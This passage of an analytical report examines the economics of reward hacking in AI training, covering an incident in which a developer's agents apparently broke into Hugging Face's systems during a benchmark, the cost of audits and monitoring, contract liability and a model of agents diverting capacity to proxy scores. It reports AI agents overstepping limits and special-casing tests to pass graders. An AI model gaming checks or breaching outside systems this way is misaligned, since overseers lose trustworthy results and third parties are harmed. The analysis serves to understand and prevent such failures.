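The company blocked the benchmark and rebuilt the affected cluster of machines, along with its database and storage. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and it moved the affected weights into restricted storage. A model that nobody can use earns no return on its training cost, which is not public.

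Other research stopped as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. When it was published on August 18, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many workloads for an upcoming model, Astra, were paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount.

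Outside experts have estimated the cost of the computing used in the investigation. OpenAI staff disclosed at a security conference that the investigation used 3 million hours of computing on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, partly to have models search more than 7 billion logs. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that three infrastructure experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, or $1.33 to $5 per hour, depending on the chips. Forlini considered $7 million a safe guess. These estimates exclude salaries, and OpenAI may have taken the computing time from its existing research budget instead of buying more, in which case it gave up other research rather than spending extra money on computing.

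Monitoring is likely to cost more than the investigation over time, because it recurs. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run a model on the work being monitored. At that rate, monitoring $35 million of computing costs $7 million, as much as Forlini's estimate for the whole investigation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for the monitoring.

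Not all of this was due to reward hacking, or even to the incident. OpenAI also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Some of the spending would have come anyway as models improved, and the incident mainly brought it forward.

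### What Hugging Face had to do

Hugging Face had to respond to an attack by models it had neither trained nor tested. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and had staff working around the clock. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, which left a little of the work to them.

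Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The figure comes from a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with input from Hugging Face. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code throughout the systems, and defenders struggled to distinguish these from real malicious software, so they rebuilt when in doubt.

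Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days.

None of this work has a public price. The only large figure comes from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in late July that OpenAI had not agreed to this or to his request for the agents' full records. The sum was for defences Delangue wanted to build, so it is a poor guide to what the attack cost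 his company.

Companies not involved in the incident also spent time on it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that nearly 700 heads of security attended a discussion of it on July 23. The alliance then advised organisations to set up response teams for AI agents, restrict the agents' internet access and rehearse an attack. Forlini reports that OpenAI's rivals also searched their own records, and that Anthropic found three unrelated cases of its models doing something similar.

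### Lost trust

Lost trust is the hardest cost to estimate, because it depends on how a company responds as well as on what went wrong. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when the incident happened. Forlini, a journalist, expected the company's response to affect the initial share price but didn't say by how much. Some observers praised OpenAI for its openness, while Delangue questioned why it hadn't been watching its agents' logs all along.

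Customers can lose trust without a public scandal. A developer who has found one special-cased patch has reason to read the next hundred more carefully, including those that are fine. If each patch takes six more minutes to review, that adds ten hours, or $1,000 at the same assumed wage. The time and the number of patches are invented, but the arithmetic suggests that the extra review could cost a customer more than the bad patch did.

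## How much checking is worth paying for

Some checks on a grader cost more than the reward hacking they prevent. A simple formula can only illustrate where a developer should stop adding checks, because no developer has published all the numbers it requires.

### A simple rule

Suppose a developer spends *s* dollars on checking each task, which leaves a share *h*(*s*) of the tasks hackable. Each hackable task costs the developer *w* during training, in wasted computing and in repairs to the model. It also causes a loss *L* after release. Customers and outsiders bear much of that loss, so the developer counts only a fraction λ of it. The average cost per task is then

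$$C(s) = s + h(s)\,(w + \lambda L)$$

and it is lowest where

$$-h'(s) = \frac{1}{w + \lambda L}$$

The left side is how much the hackable share falls when the developer spends one more dollar per task on checking. The developer should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. If a hackable task costs $500 in total, another dollar of checking per task is worthwhile only if it lowers the hackable share by at least 0.2 percentage points.

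The condition assumes diminishing returns, meaning that the first dollars spent on checking catch the most hackable tasks. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the developer should spend nothing.

To see how the budget responds to the size of the loss, assume that 20 percent of tasks are hackable at first and that every $20 of checking halves the share. (Both numbers are invented.)

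| Cost of a hackable task, $w + \lambda L$ | Best spending per task | Hackable share left |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | 20% |
| $500 | $36 | 5.8% |
| $1,000 | $56 | 2.9% |
| $2,000 | $76 | 1.4% |

Once checking is worthwhile, doubling the loss justifies halving the hackable share one more time, which costs another $20 per task. A developer whose estimate of the loss is off by a factor of two will therefore set a budget only $20 per task too high or too low. An error by a factor of 20 is more serious because it can lead the developer to pay for checking that isn't worthwhile, or to skip checking that is.

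Following the rule never means removing every hackable task. Reflection AI set a stricter standard, defining high-quality tasks as ones with "zero noise in their rewards", and tried to meet it largely by discarding tasks.

### The argument that cheap tasks waste compute

Outsiders can estimate the computing power used on a task better than any other part of *w*. Mechanize based its August 2025 argument on the cost of that computing power. It estimated that an attempt at a training task then in use at leading developers took about 100,000 tokens on average. Epoch AI had found that such transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so Mechanize projected 500,000 tokens per attempt within a year. It assumed 64 attempts per task, as in DeepSeek's training of its R1 model, and valued the tokens at $15 per million, the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output.

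At 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts and $15 per million tokens, a task costs $480 to use in one training run. Developers reuse tasks in research and in later runs, and five uses cost $2,400. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, five uses cost $480, which is consistent with the company's claim that paying much less than $500 for a task was already inefficient.

Mechanize argues that tasks and computing power are complements, so a developer who skimps on one wastes much of what it spends on the other. It compares spending $2,400 of compute on a $100 task to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. It predicted that spending per task on both would rise in proportion, and that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

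Mechanize sells tasks, but it published every step of the calculation, so a sceptic can change the inputs. Even if the compute figure is correct, a developer can't decide what to pay without knowing how much each extra dollar improves a task ($h'(s)$ in the rule), and the argument includes no data on this. If 30 cents of machine auditing removes most of the hackable tasks, the developer can protect $2,400 of compute without spending thousands on the task.

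The token price is also open to dispute. Mechanize treats it as an opportunity cost, because a developer could sell the same computing power to customers instead of training with it. This is right only if customers would buy that many more tokens at that price; otherwise, the cost of the hardware is a better measure. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged during 2026 while the cost of renting chips rose. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down.

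### Testing the figure on a real training run

Other estimates of the compute cost per task are far lower. A post on Redwood Research's blog estimated $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's figures imply $7.50 per attempt. One reader objected that the post's estimate was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, because training might take 100 steps of 100 attempts each, or 10,000 in total. But a training run normally spreads its attempts over many tasks, so this total is a poor guide to the number of attempts per task.

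Reflection AI has published enough about the training of its model, Beam, to check these estimates. The reinforcement learning used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 7.06 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or about 7 for each of the nearly one million tasks. The run produced more than 100 million attempts, or just over 100 per task, which is near the low end of the Redwood Research post's range.

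The company hasn't published what it paid per GPU-hour, and rental prices vary widely. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which tracks offers from more than 35 providers, lists a GB300 from $4.31 an hour, though a company may not be able to rent thousands of chips at that price. The cloud provider CoreWeave quotes GB300 prices only on request, but its *Instance Pricing* lists four of the older GB200 chips at $42 an hour, or $10.50 each. For the closely related B300, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports an implied price of $10.85 on November 28.

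| Rental price used | Per GPU-hour | Whole run | Per task | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest GB300 on GPUTable | $4.31 | $30 million | $30 | $0.30 |
| GB200 list price at CoreWeave | $10.50 | $74 million | $74 | $0.74 |
| B300 price in EconoTimes | $10.85 | $77 million | $77 | $0.77 |

The last two columns assume one million tasks and 100 million attempts. None of the prices is stable. The B300's price fell 5.7 percent in one week, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of chips.

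Reflection AI's own spending provides a rough check. The company agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). If the four-week run cost as much as a full month of that contract, that would be about $150 per task. But the run may have used other machines, and the company also needs computing power for other work.

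Mechanize's $480 per run is between 6 and 16 times the rental cost of Beam's average task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mechanize, which was writing about flagship models and long tasks. Beam is cheap to run because it uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights for each token. Its tasks also included many mathematics questions, which need less computing than long agentic work, and only about 2 percent of its attempts took more than an hour. The rental estimate also excludes earlier experiments. Mechanize's figure could be about right for the hardest software tasks at a leading developer, but it looks several times too high as an average for a large run.

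The assumption of five uses is also uncertain, because a task stops being useful once the model can solve it reliably. During Beam's run, the share of competitive programming problems that the model reliably solved rose from about 10 percent to about 70 percent. The next model would learn very little from many of those problems. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 percent.

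If a task lasts for five runs like Beam's, the compute used on it costs $150 to $385 in total. By Mechanize's reasoning, that would justify paying a few hundred dollars for an average task instead of a few thousand. The compute used on a task in a single run costs less than even a $200 task, which may help explain why Reflection AI found vendors' tasks expensive and built many of its own.

### Whether prices rose as predicted

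Mechanize's forecast was for about August 2026. The latest public prices come from Barber and Denain, whose interviews date from around the beginning of that year, less than halfway through the forecast period. Prices were then usually $200 to $2,000, so only the top of the range came close to "a few thousand dollars". No later public figures show whether typical prices have since risen to the forecast level.

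The way developers obtain tasks gives some indirect evidence. Mechanize expected them to move from automatically generated tasks to ones that full-time experts build by hand. Reflection AI instead found that its own automated pipelines could provide the quality, difficulty and quantity it needed. One founder also told Barber and Denain that developers were doing "substantially more in-housing". But Reflection AI rejected most of its candidate tasks, which fits Mechanize's prediction that developers would favour quality over quantity. Developers may be able to get that quality by generating many cheap tasks and filtering them strictly.

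Companies as a whole still spent far less on tasks than on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. These figures describe different companies, and the second covers much more than reinforcement learning, so they don't give the ratio between the two kinds of spending for any one task.

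### A worked example with 1,000 tasks

Suppose a developer has 1,000 programming tasks, each with a reference solution and automated tests. It can train on them as they are, or it can first have a model attack every grader. For the tasks this flags, it can have a model write new tests, have engineers repair the graders, or discard the tasks and buy replacements.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
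|---|---|---|
| Hackable tasks before checking | 200 of 1,000 | Assumed, close to the 22 and 23 percent that Rajan found in samples from two public benchmarks |
| Hackable tasks that the audit flags | 160 | Assumed |
| Sound tasks that it flags by mistake | 40 | Assumed |
| Machine audit | $0.29 per task | Measured by Rajan |
| Machine repair | $0.70 per flagged task | Measured, from the most expensive of Rajan's four repair runs |
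| Machine repairs that work | Half | Assumed |
| Engineers' repairs | $200 per flagged task | Two hours, the highest estimate from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, at an assumed $100 an hour |
| Engineers' repairs that work | 90% | Assumed |
| Replacement task | $500 or $10 | Assumed, to represent a vendor's task and a machine-made one |

The assumption that the audit finds 80 percent of the hackable tasks has some support. In Rajan's audit, one run of the newer model found on average about four-fifths of the tasks that three runs found together. But some flaws probably escaped all three runs, so the true share may be lower. The assumption about machine repairs has less support, because nobody has measured how often a slightly different hack gets past a new test.

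A developer that discards flagged tasks has to buy more than one replacement for each, on average, because some of the replacements will be hackable too. If the audit flags one task in five, the developer has to buy 1,250 tasks to end up with 1,000. About 50 of those 1,000 will still be hackable.

The table below gives the total cost for two values of $w + \lambda L$. The first, $75, is roughly the compute cost of an average Beam task at the higher rental prices. The second is Mechanize's $2,400. Both assume that all the compute spent on a hackable task is wasted, which is probably too pessimistic, since the model can also learn from its honest attempts. Neither includes any loss after release.

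| Option | Cost of checking and replacements | Hackable tasks left | Total cost at $75 per hackable task | Total cost at $2,400 per hackable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | $0 | 200 | $15,000 | $480,000 |
| Machine audit and machine repair | $430 | 120 | $9,400 | $288,400 |
| Machine audit, repair by engineers | $40,300 | 56 | $44,500 | $174,700 |
| Machine audit, replacements at $500 | $125,400 | 50 | $129,100 | $245,400 |
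| Machine audit, replacements at $10 | $2,900 | 50 | $6,600 | $122,900 |

The machine audit with machine repair beats no checking in both columns. It pays for itself if a hackable task costs the developer more than about $5, which is well below the $30 that compute for each task costs at the lowest rental price. This conclusion would hold despite large errors in the assumptions. However, it applies only to tasks that a machine can check against a reference solution, and only if the developer runs every new test on that solution before using the test.

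Engineers are harder to justify. They cost about $39,900 more than machine repair and leave 64 fewer hackable tasks, so they are worth hiring only if each of those tasks would otherwise have cost at least $620. At Beam's cost, five runs on such a task would waste only $375, which is too little to justify engineers. With Mechanize's figure, they are easily worth the money.

Discarding and repairing leave almost the same number of hackable tasks, so the choice between them depends mainly on the price of a replacement task. In this example, discarding is cheaper if a replacement costs less than about $160. This fits Reflection AI's decision to discard hackable terminal tasks.

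Changing the other assumptions moves the $620 threshold for hiring engineers, in some cases considerably:

| Change | Hackable-task cost at which engineers become worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | $620 |
| Half as many hackable tasks at the start | $780 |
| Engineers cost $50 an hour | $310 |
| 80 percent of machine repairs work | $2,490 |
| 25 percent of machine repairs work | $380 |

Of these, the reliability of machine repairs matters most, and a developer could measure it cheaply by attacking the repaired tasks again. The cost of a hackable task affects the decision even more. The two compute estimates of that cost differ by a factor of 32, and neither includes the loss after release.

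With $75 of wasted compute, the developer's share of the later loss has to reach about $550 per hackable task before engineers are worth hiring. If each bad patch costs $33 to $50 in rework, as METR's estimate implies, and the developer bore the whole loss, one hackable task would have to cause 11 to 17 bad patches over the life of the model. If the developer bore a tenth of the loss, a share chosen only for illustration, the task would have to cause 110 to 170. Either number is conceivable for a model that writes code for many thousands of customers. Nobody has traced bad patches back to individual training tasks, so there is no evidence on which is closer to the actual number.

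### Where the rule breaks down

The formula adds up losses one task at a time, so it can be badly wrong when one trick works on every task. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the keyword "python" was such a trick, and it ruined a model's arithmetic.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 tasks has a 1 percent chance of ruining a run that costs $75 million. The expected loss is $750,000, more than any total in the worked example. Divided among 200 hackable tasks, it comes to $3,750 each, so hiring engineers would clearly be worth the money. The 1 percent is invented, and a developer that notices the problem halfway through and can return to an earlier version of the model would lose much less than the whole run. But even a small chance of a ruined run can have a higher expected cost than all the compute wasted on individual tasks.

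A developer can also overestimate the loss from hackable tasks. In the MBPP experiment, weak tests with unrelated gaps did almost no measurable harm, so charging $75 for every hackable task would have been too much. Whether one trick works on many tasks matters more than how many tasks are hackable. Finding the same trick in 50 tasks is therefore a stronger reason to spend money than finding 50 unrelated gaps.

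Developers can use short trial runs to find shared tricks before an expensive run. For its office tasks, Reflection AI trained on candidate tasks under the same reward setup it would use later, then revised or removed the ones that caused trouble. Trial runs cover thousands of tasks at once, so their cost doesn't fit easily into a formula based on spending per task. They also reduce *w*, because the developer finds a hack before using most of the compute. A lower *w* makes it less worthwhile to inspect each task in advance.

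The value of *h*(*s*) also changes with the model. In Rajan's audit, the share of graders that could be hacked rose from 22 to 58 percent when a newer model attacked the same graders. If the hackable share of a developer's tasks rises from 20 to 50 percent, the expected waste at $75 per hackable task rises from $15 to $37.50 per task, even with the same spending on checking. This complicates Mechanize's point about reuse. Five uses spread the cost of a check over more training, but one check may not stay reliable for all five. Repeating a machine audit before each of five runs would cost about $1.45 per task. Repeating an engineer's review that often would cost more than many tasks are worth, so it makes sense to save engineers for the tasks that the latest audit flags.

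The formula also takes the number of tasks as fixed. As Mechanize points out, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between better tasks and more of them. If tasks cost $200 each and checking adds $40, the same money buys a sixth fewer tasks. Whether the checking is worthwhile then depends on how much the model would have learned from the missing tasks, which the formula leaves out. A developer that is short of difficult tasks may also lose more than the purchase price when it discards a good one by mistake.

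The largest gap is still *L*. A rare, expensive incident can look small when a developer divides the cost among all its tasks. Forlini guessed that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in cost $7 million. Spread over 200,000 hackable tasks, a fifth of a pool the size of Beam's, that is only $35 per task. A loss of $100 million would be $500 per task. Adding $75 of wasted compute would bring the total to $575, just short of the $620 that would justify engineers. Neither the $35 nor the $500 is an estimate of OpenAI's actual *L*, because its number of training tasks is not public and it blamed the incident only partly on rewards.

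A developer can still use the rule to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify a check. For programming tasks, a machine audit is justified if the loss is more than a few dollars, so a developer can justify one without knowing *L*. Checking by engineers is justified only if the loss is hundreds of dollars, so the decision depends on how much of the loss after release falls on the company that pays them.

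## Who bears the losses

AI developers rarely have to compensate anyone for bad work that their models learned from weak graders. Their contracts leave most of the risk with customers, and liability law mainly covers injuries and damaged property, whereas a bad patch usually wastes someone's time and money. The share of later losses that a developer counts, λ in the rule above, is therefore probably small. In the worked example, hiring engineers paid off once the developer's part of the later loss reached about $550 per hackable task. A developer that bears 1 percent of the loss would hire them only if each such task cost customers and outsiders at least about $55,000.

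### What task vendors promise

Most contracts between task vendors and AI developers are private. Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement* (2024) is public, but any offline agreement the customer has signed overrides it, and a developer spending millions of dollars has probably negotiated one.

Scale AI's *Legacy Product Terms* cover labelling work that customers ordered on demand from remote workers. In them, the company warns that it "cannot control the quality of Output for Tasks" and leaves it to the customer to describe the work accurately. These terms are out of date and concern labels rather than graders, so they are weak evidence of what developers get today.

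A developer could ask for an acceptance test that a batch of tasks must pass before payment. If the contract requires only that the reference solution passes and the unchanged program fails, the invoice task qualifies despite its special case. A stricter clause could oblige the vendor to repair or replace any task that a model hacks. That clause would have to name the model, because newer models can often hack graders that older ones couldn't. A vendor that guaranteed its tasks against future models would take on a risk it can't measure, and would presumably charge for it.

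The vendor would also depend on the developer for evidence, since only the developer has the rollouts. Without such a clause, a developer that finds a hack six months after delivery probably has to bear the loss.

### What developers promise their business customers

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers receive the model's outputs "as is". Anthropic doesn't promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors, and customers have to judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. Neither side can owe the other more than the fees of the previous 12 months. Lost profits, lost data and the cost of a substitute don't count at all. These limits apply even to negligence and to losses that Anthropic could have foreseen, as far as the law allows. (California law governs the terms for most customers outside Europe, and it doesn't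 let a company exempt itself from liability for fraud or wilful injury.)

An accounting firm that pays $500 a month could therefore recover at most $6,000, however large the error. It would first have to show that Anthropic had broken a promise, and Anthropic made none about the quality of a patch. The terms date from June 2025 and were still in force in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an entry in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms.

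OpenAI goes slightly further by warranting, in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Documentation mostly describes how a service works, so a special-cased patch probably wouldn't breach this warranty. The customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating the output. The 12-month cap is the same as Anthropic's, except that it doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer might try to use that exception against a developer that knew its graders were hackable and trained on them anyway, but would need records that only the developer has to prove it. The agreement now online is dated January 1, 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* lists the same cap and the same exclusion of indirect losses.

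OpenAI's agreement also requires a customer to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues the company over an application the customer built with its models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf and for overseeing it in proportion to the possible consequences.

Both companies accept the risk that a third party will claim a model's output infringes its intellectual property. The developer defends the customer and pays any damages, with some exceptions, and the liability cap doesn't apply. Such claims can arise from the developer's choice of training data, which customers can't inspect. Customers can't inspect the graders either, but they get no similar protection if the model does bad work.

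There are decent reasons for the difference. The same faulty patch might cost a hobbyist nothing and a payroll company millions, and only the customer knows how much it could lose. A fully compensated customer would also have less reason to review the work. These are good arguments against unlimited liability but weaker arguments for no warranty at all, because reviewing the work doesn't protect a customer from faults that its own tests don't catch.

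Most bad patches cost a customer too little to justify a legal dispute, so the losses would go uncompensated even without the cap. METR's estimate implies $33 to $50 of rework per patch. Anthropic's customers also agree to settle disputes by arbitration and give up the right to join a class action. If 100,000 customers each lose $50, their losses total $5 million, and probably none of them will file a claim.

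Large buyers get somewhat better terms. OpenAI's terms for US federal agencies, approved in April 2026, drop the customer's duty to cover OpenAI's costs and lift the liability cap for fraud and for injuries or deaths caused by negligence. The federal version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* adds a warranty that Anthropic developed its services to operate in accordance with their model cards, which describe each model. A flaw disclosed in a card presumably doesn't breach the warranty. Anthropic used a similar document to disclose that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to special-case tests. Reporting reward hacking is useful, but a warranty like this gives a developer more reason to report it than to prevent it.

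### Paying for quality

A contract could also tie the seller's income to the quality of the work. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse a buyer who hands a task to an agent and can't observe which language model the agent uses or how many tokens it spends. An agent paid by the token gains from being long-winded. In their alternative, the agent receives a share α of the value of its output. Quality rises with the number of tokens *x* towards a ceiling *M*:

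$$q = M\,(1 - e^{-kx})$$

Here *k* is how quickly quality approaches the ceiling, and *c* is the cost of a token relative to the value of quality to the buyer. The agent does no work unless its share of the value exceeds $\tau = c/(Mk)$. When only one model is available, the buyer does best by offering a share of $\sqrt{\tau}$. If τ is 0.04, the agent gets 20 percent of the value and delivers 80 percent of the maximum quality.

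Payment by results can make sellers work harder, but it assumes that the buyer can observe quality, and reward hacking undermines that assumption. A buyer with only one test would pay in full for an invoice patch that special-cases that test, so the buyer still needs a good grader of its own.

### Customised models and resold models

Customers who have a model trained for their own purposes get even less protection. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) cover a service on which customers fine-tune models. The company accepts "no responsibility or liability" in connection with creating a fine-tuned model. Customers must make sure their data is "appropriate and sufficient" for training, and fees are normally non-refundable. An enterprise customer can sign a separate agreement that overrides these terms.

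Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow for fine-tuning but don't mention the quality of the resulting model, so the general "as is" clause presumably applies. For any service it labels a beta, Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI excludes beta services from its warranties and indemnities.

This division of risk makes more sense for fine-tuning than for general models, because the customer usually writes the grader and decides what counts as success. But the fine-tuning service sees far more training runs than any of its customers, so it is more likely to recognise a reward curve that looks too good, and these terms give it no contractual reason to tell the customer.

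Companies that build products on language models in turn pass the risk on to their customers. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, disclaims liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for anything that follows from a customer accepting an output or failing to review it. If the accounting firm had used a coding agent sold on these terms, merging the patch would have left it with the loss.

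The supplier that received 3 instead of 3,400 can still demand the missing 3,397 from whoever owed the money. The accounting firm then has to correct the payment, repair the software and search for other invoices with commas in them. It bears the cost of this work, and its contracts give it almost no way to recover that cost from its own suppliers.

### What liability law adds

A contract binds only the parties to it, so a liability cap in OpenAI's contract with a customer doesn't bind an outsider such as Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July. But an outsider needs a legal basis for its claim, and this is often hard to find for purely financial losses.

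The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract.

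Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the accounting firm can't if it is a company. Claimants can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They can't recover for property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial loss, such as the cost of repairing a bad patch or chasing an unpaid invoice.

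Most of the losses described so far therefore fall outside the directive. It would apply if a special-cased repair disabled a safety check in a consumer's heating system and the house burned down. The family could claim against the manufacturer of the system and the maker of any defective component, including software. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. This rule could cover a business that fine-tunes a model with a poor grader and sells the result. Task vendors are probably not liable under the directive, because a training task influences a model without becoming part of the product, but courts haven't settled the question.

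The rules on evidence may affect checking more than the rules on damages do. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes the product defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A developer with audit records would be better placed to rebut such a presumption, though the same records could show that it knew about a fault.

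Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. A developer would struggle to use it for a fault that a 30-cent audit would have revealed. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make it easier to sue over negligence involving AI, but withdrew them in 2025. Businesses that lose money still have to rely on their contracts and national law.

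The United States has no general federal law on product liability, so the rules differ by state. Most states apply some form of the economic loss rule, under which a buyer who suffers only financial loss from a defective product can sue only under the contract, not for negligence or a product defect. The accounting firm would therefore have to rely on its contract, which gives it no compensation. The rule has exceptions, such as fraud.

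Injured people have better prospects, but courts disagree on whether software is a product at all. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a teenage user, but only where they concerned defects in the app's design. Even if a court treats software as a product, a claimant would have to connect an injury to how a company trained its model, which would be very hard without access to the graders and the rollouts.

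### Insurance

Insurers could put a price on careless training by charging more to cover models whose developers check less. Standard general liability policies in the United States aren't well suited to this, because they cover injuries and damage to tangible property and don't count electronic data as tangible. They would seldom pay for a bad patch, whether or not AI was involved. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for harm arising from generative AI, which the company Verisk drafted for the industry. Each insurer decides whether to use them.

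Errors-and-omissions insurance is more relevant because it covers clients' financial losses from faulty professional or technical services. A software firm that delivers a bad patch to a client may be able to claim on such a policy, unless the insurer has added an AI exclusion to that policy too. This coverage protects the firm and its client but puts no direct pressure on the AI developer, which neither buys the policy nor pays higher premiums after a claim.

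A few insurers cover the performance of AI itself. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells policies that pay when a system falls short of an agreed level of performance. But if a model games the test that defines its performance, its score meets the agreed level even though its real performance doesn't, and the insurer owes nothing. An insurer that wanted to cover reward hacking would need tests that the developer hadn't used in training, and would have to replace them as models improve.

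### Losses that nobody compensates

An externality is a cost that falls on others without compensation, and economists usually conclude that companies spend too little on preventing it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) finds that this doesn't always hold for verification. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which firms delegate work to AI agents that partly pursue their own goals.

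Each firm owns an amount *A* of AI capacity. Its agent puts *a* of this into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to an unauthorised task that earns a proxy score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

$$m\,\Pi(a) + \psi \log\left(1 + \frac{b}{b_0}\right)$$

Here Π is the firm's profit, *m* is the share of profit that people can expect to keep after shared losses, and ψ is the weight the agent gives to the proxy score. The constant $b_0$ controls how quickly the reward for further diversion declines. The owner knows what the agent values but can't directly enforce how it uses the capacity.

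Diversion also endangers everyone else. If *X* is the total diversion by all firms, the probability of a loss that hits the whole economy is

$$q = 1 - e^{-\xi X}$$

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. When the loss occurs, workers and owners keep only a fraction ρ of their income. Each firm is too small to affect *q* noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution. This is the externality.

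When agents divert more capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which discourages further diversion. But more diversion also makes the shared loss more likely. The loss reduces profits but not the proxy score, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agent. If this second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at either low or high diversion. With one set of illustrative numbers, Pinter finds equilibria with about 3, 35 and 87 percent of capacity diverted, of which the middle one is unstable.

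### Why firms may buy too much verification

In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification of intensity *s*, for example hidden tests that make it harder to earn credit for code that doesn't do what the firm needs. Verification reduces the weight on the proxy score and costs more the further it goes:

$$\psi(s) = \psi_{\text{base}}\,e^{-s}, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{\kappa_s s^2}{2}$$

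The constant $\kappa_s$ scales the cost of verification. Each additional unit of *s* removes about 63 percent of the remaining weight, and doubling *s* quadruples the cost.

An owner deciding how much verification to buy assumes that wages will stay the same, which is reasonable for one firm. But when all firms verify more, useful production expands, they compete for the same workers, and wages rise. Useful AI work becomes less profitable than owners expected, and the agents resume some of their diversion, so every owner has overestimated the benefit of verification. Without shared risk, firms would therefore buy slightly too much verification, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off.

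Shared risk pushes firms toward buying too little verification, because each firm's verification also protects the others. Whether firms buy too much or too little overall depends on which effect is larger. Pinter doesn't calculate this, but the model's equations allow a rough comparison, using values Pinter collected by asking four language models for three assessments each. The table gives the benefit to society for every $100 of extra profit that owners expect from a little more verification.

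| Assessment | Extra output | Value of reduced shared risk | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared risk | $92 | $0 | $92 |
| Lowest total among the 12 assessments | $92 | $7 | just under $100 |
| Highest total among the 12 assessments | $93 | $34 | $128 |

In 11 of the 12 assessments, the total is above $100, which means that firms buy too little verification. In the other, they buy almost exactly the right amount. The calculation assumes that each firm has already bought as much verification as suits it. Because the inputs are guesses by language models, the table shows how the two effects can offset each other and does not estimate their actual size. Across the 12 assessments, agents divert 1.0 to 6.6 percent of capacity, and the yearly probability of a shared loss is 0.10 to 1.33 percent.

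### Why shifting money to verification helps

The second result doesn't depend on which effect is larger. Suppose each firm has 100 units of AI capacity, of which 94 do useful work and 6 go to the proxy task. All firms then cut their capacity by one unit and spend the savings on verification. Owners had already balanced the two kinds of spending so that the last dollar spent on either bought the same amount of useful work. The shift therefore leaves useful work at about 94 units and reduces diversion from 6 to 5.

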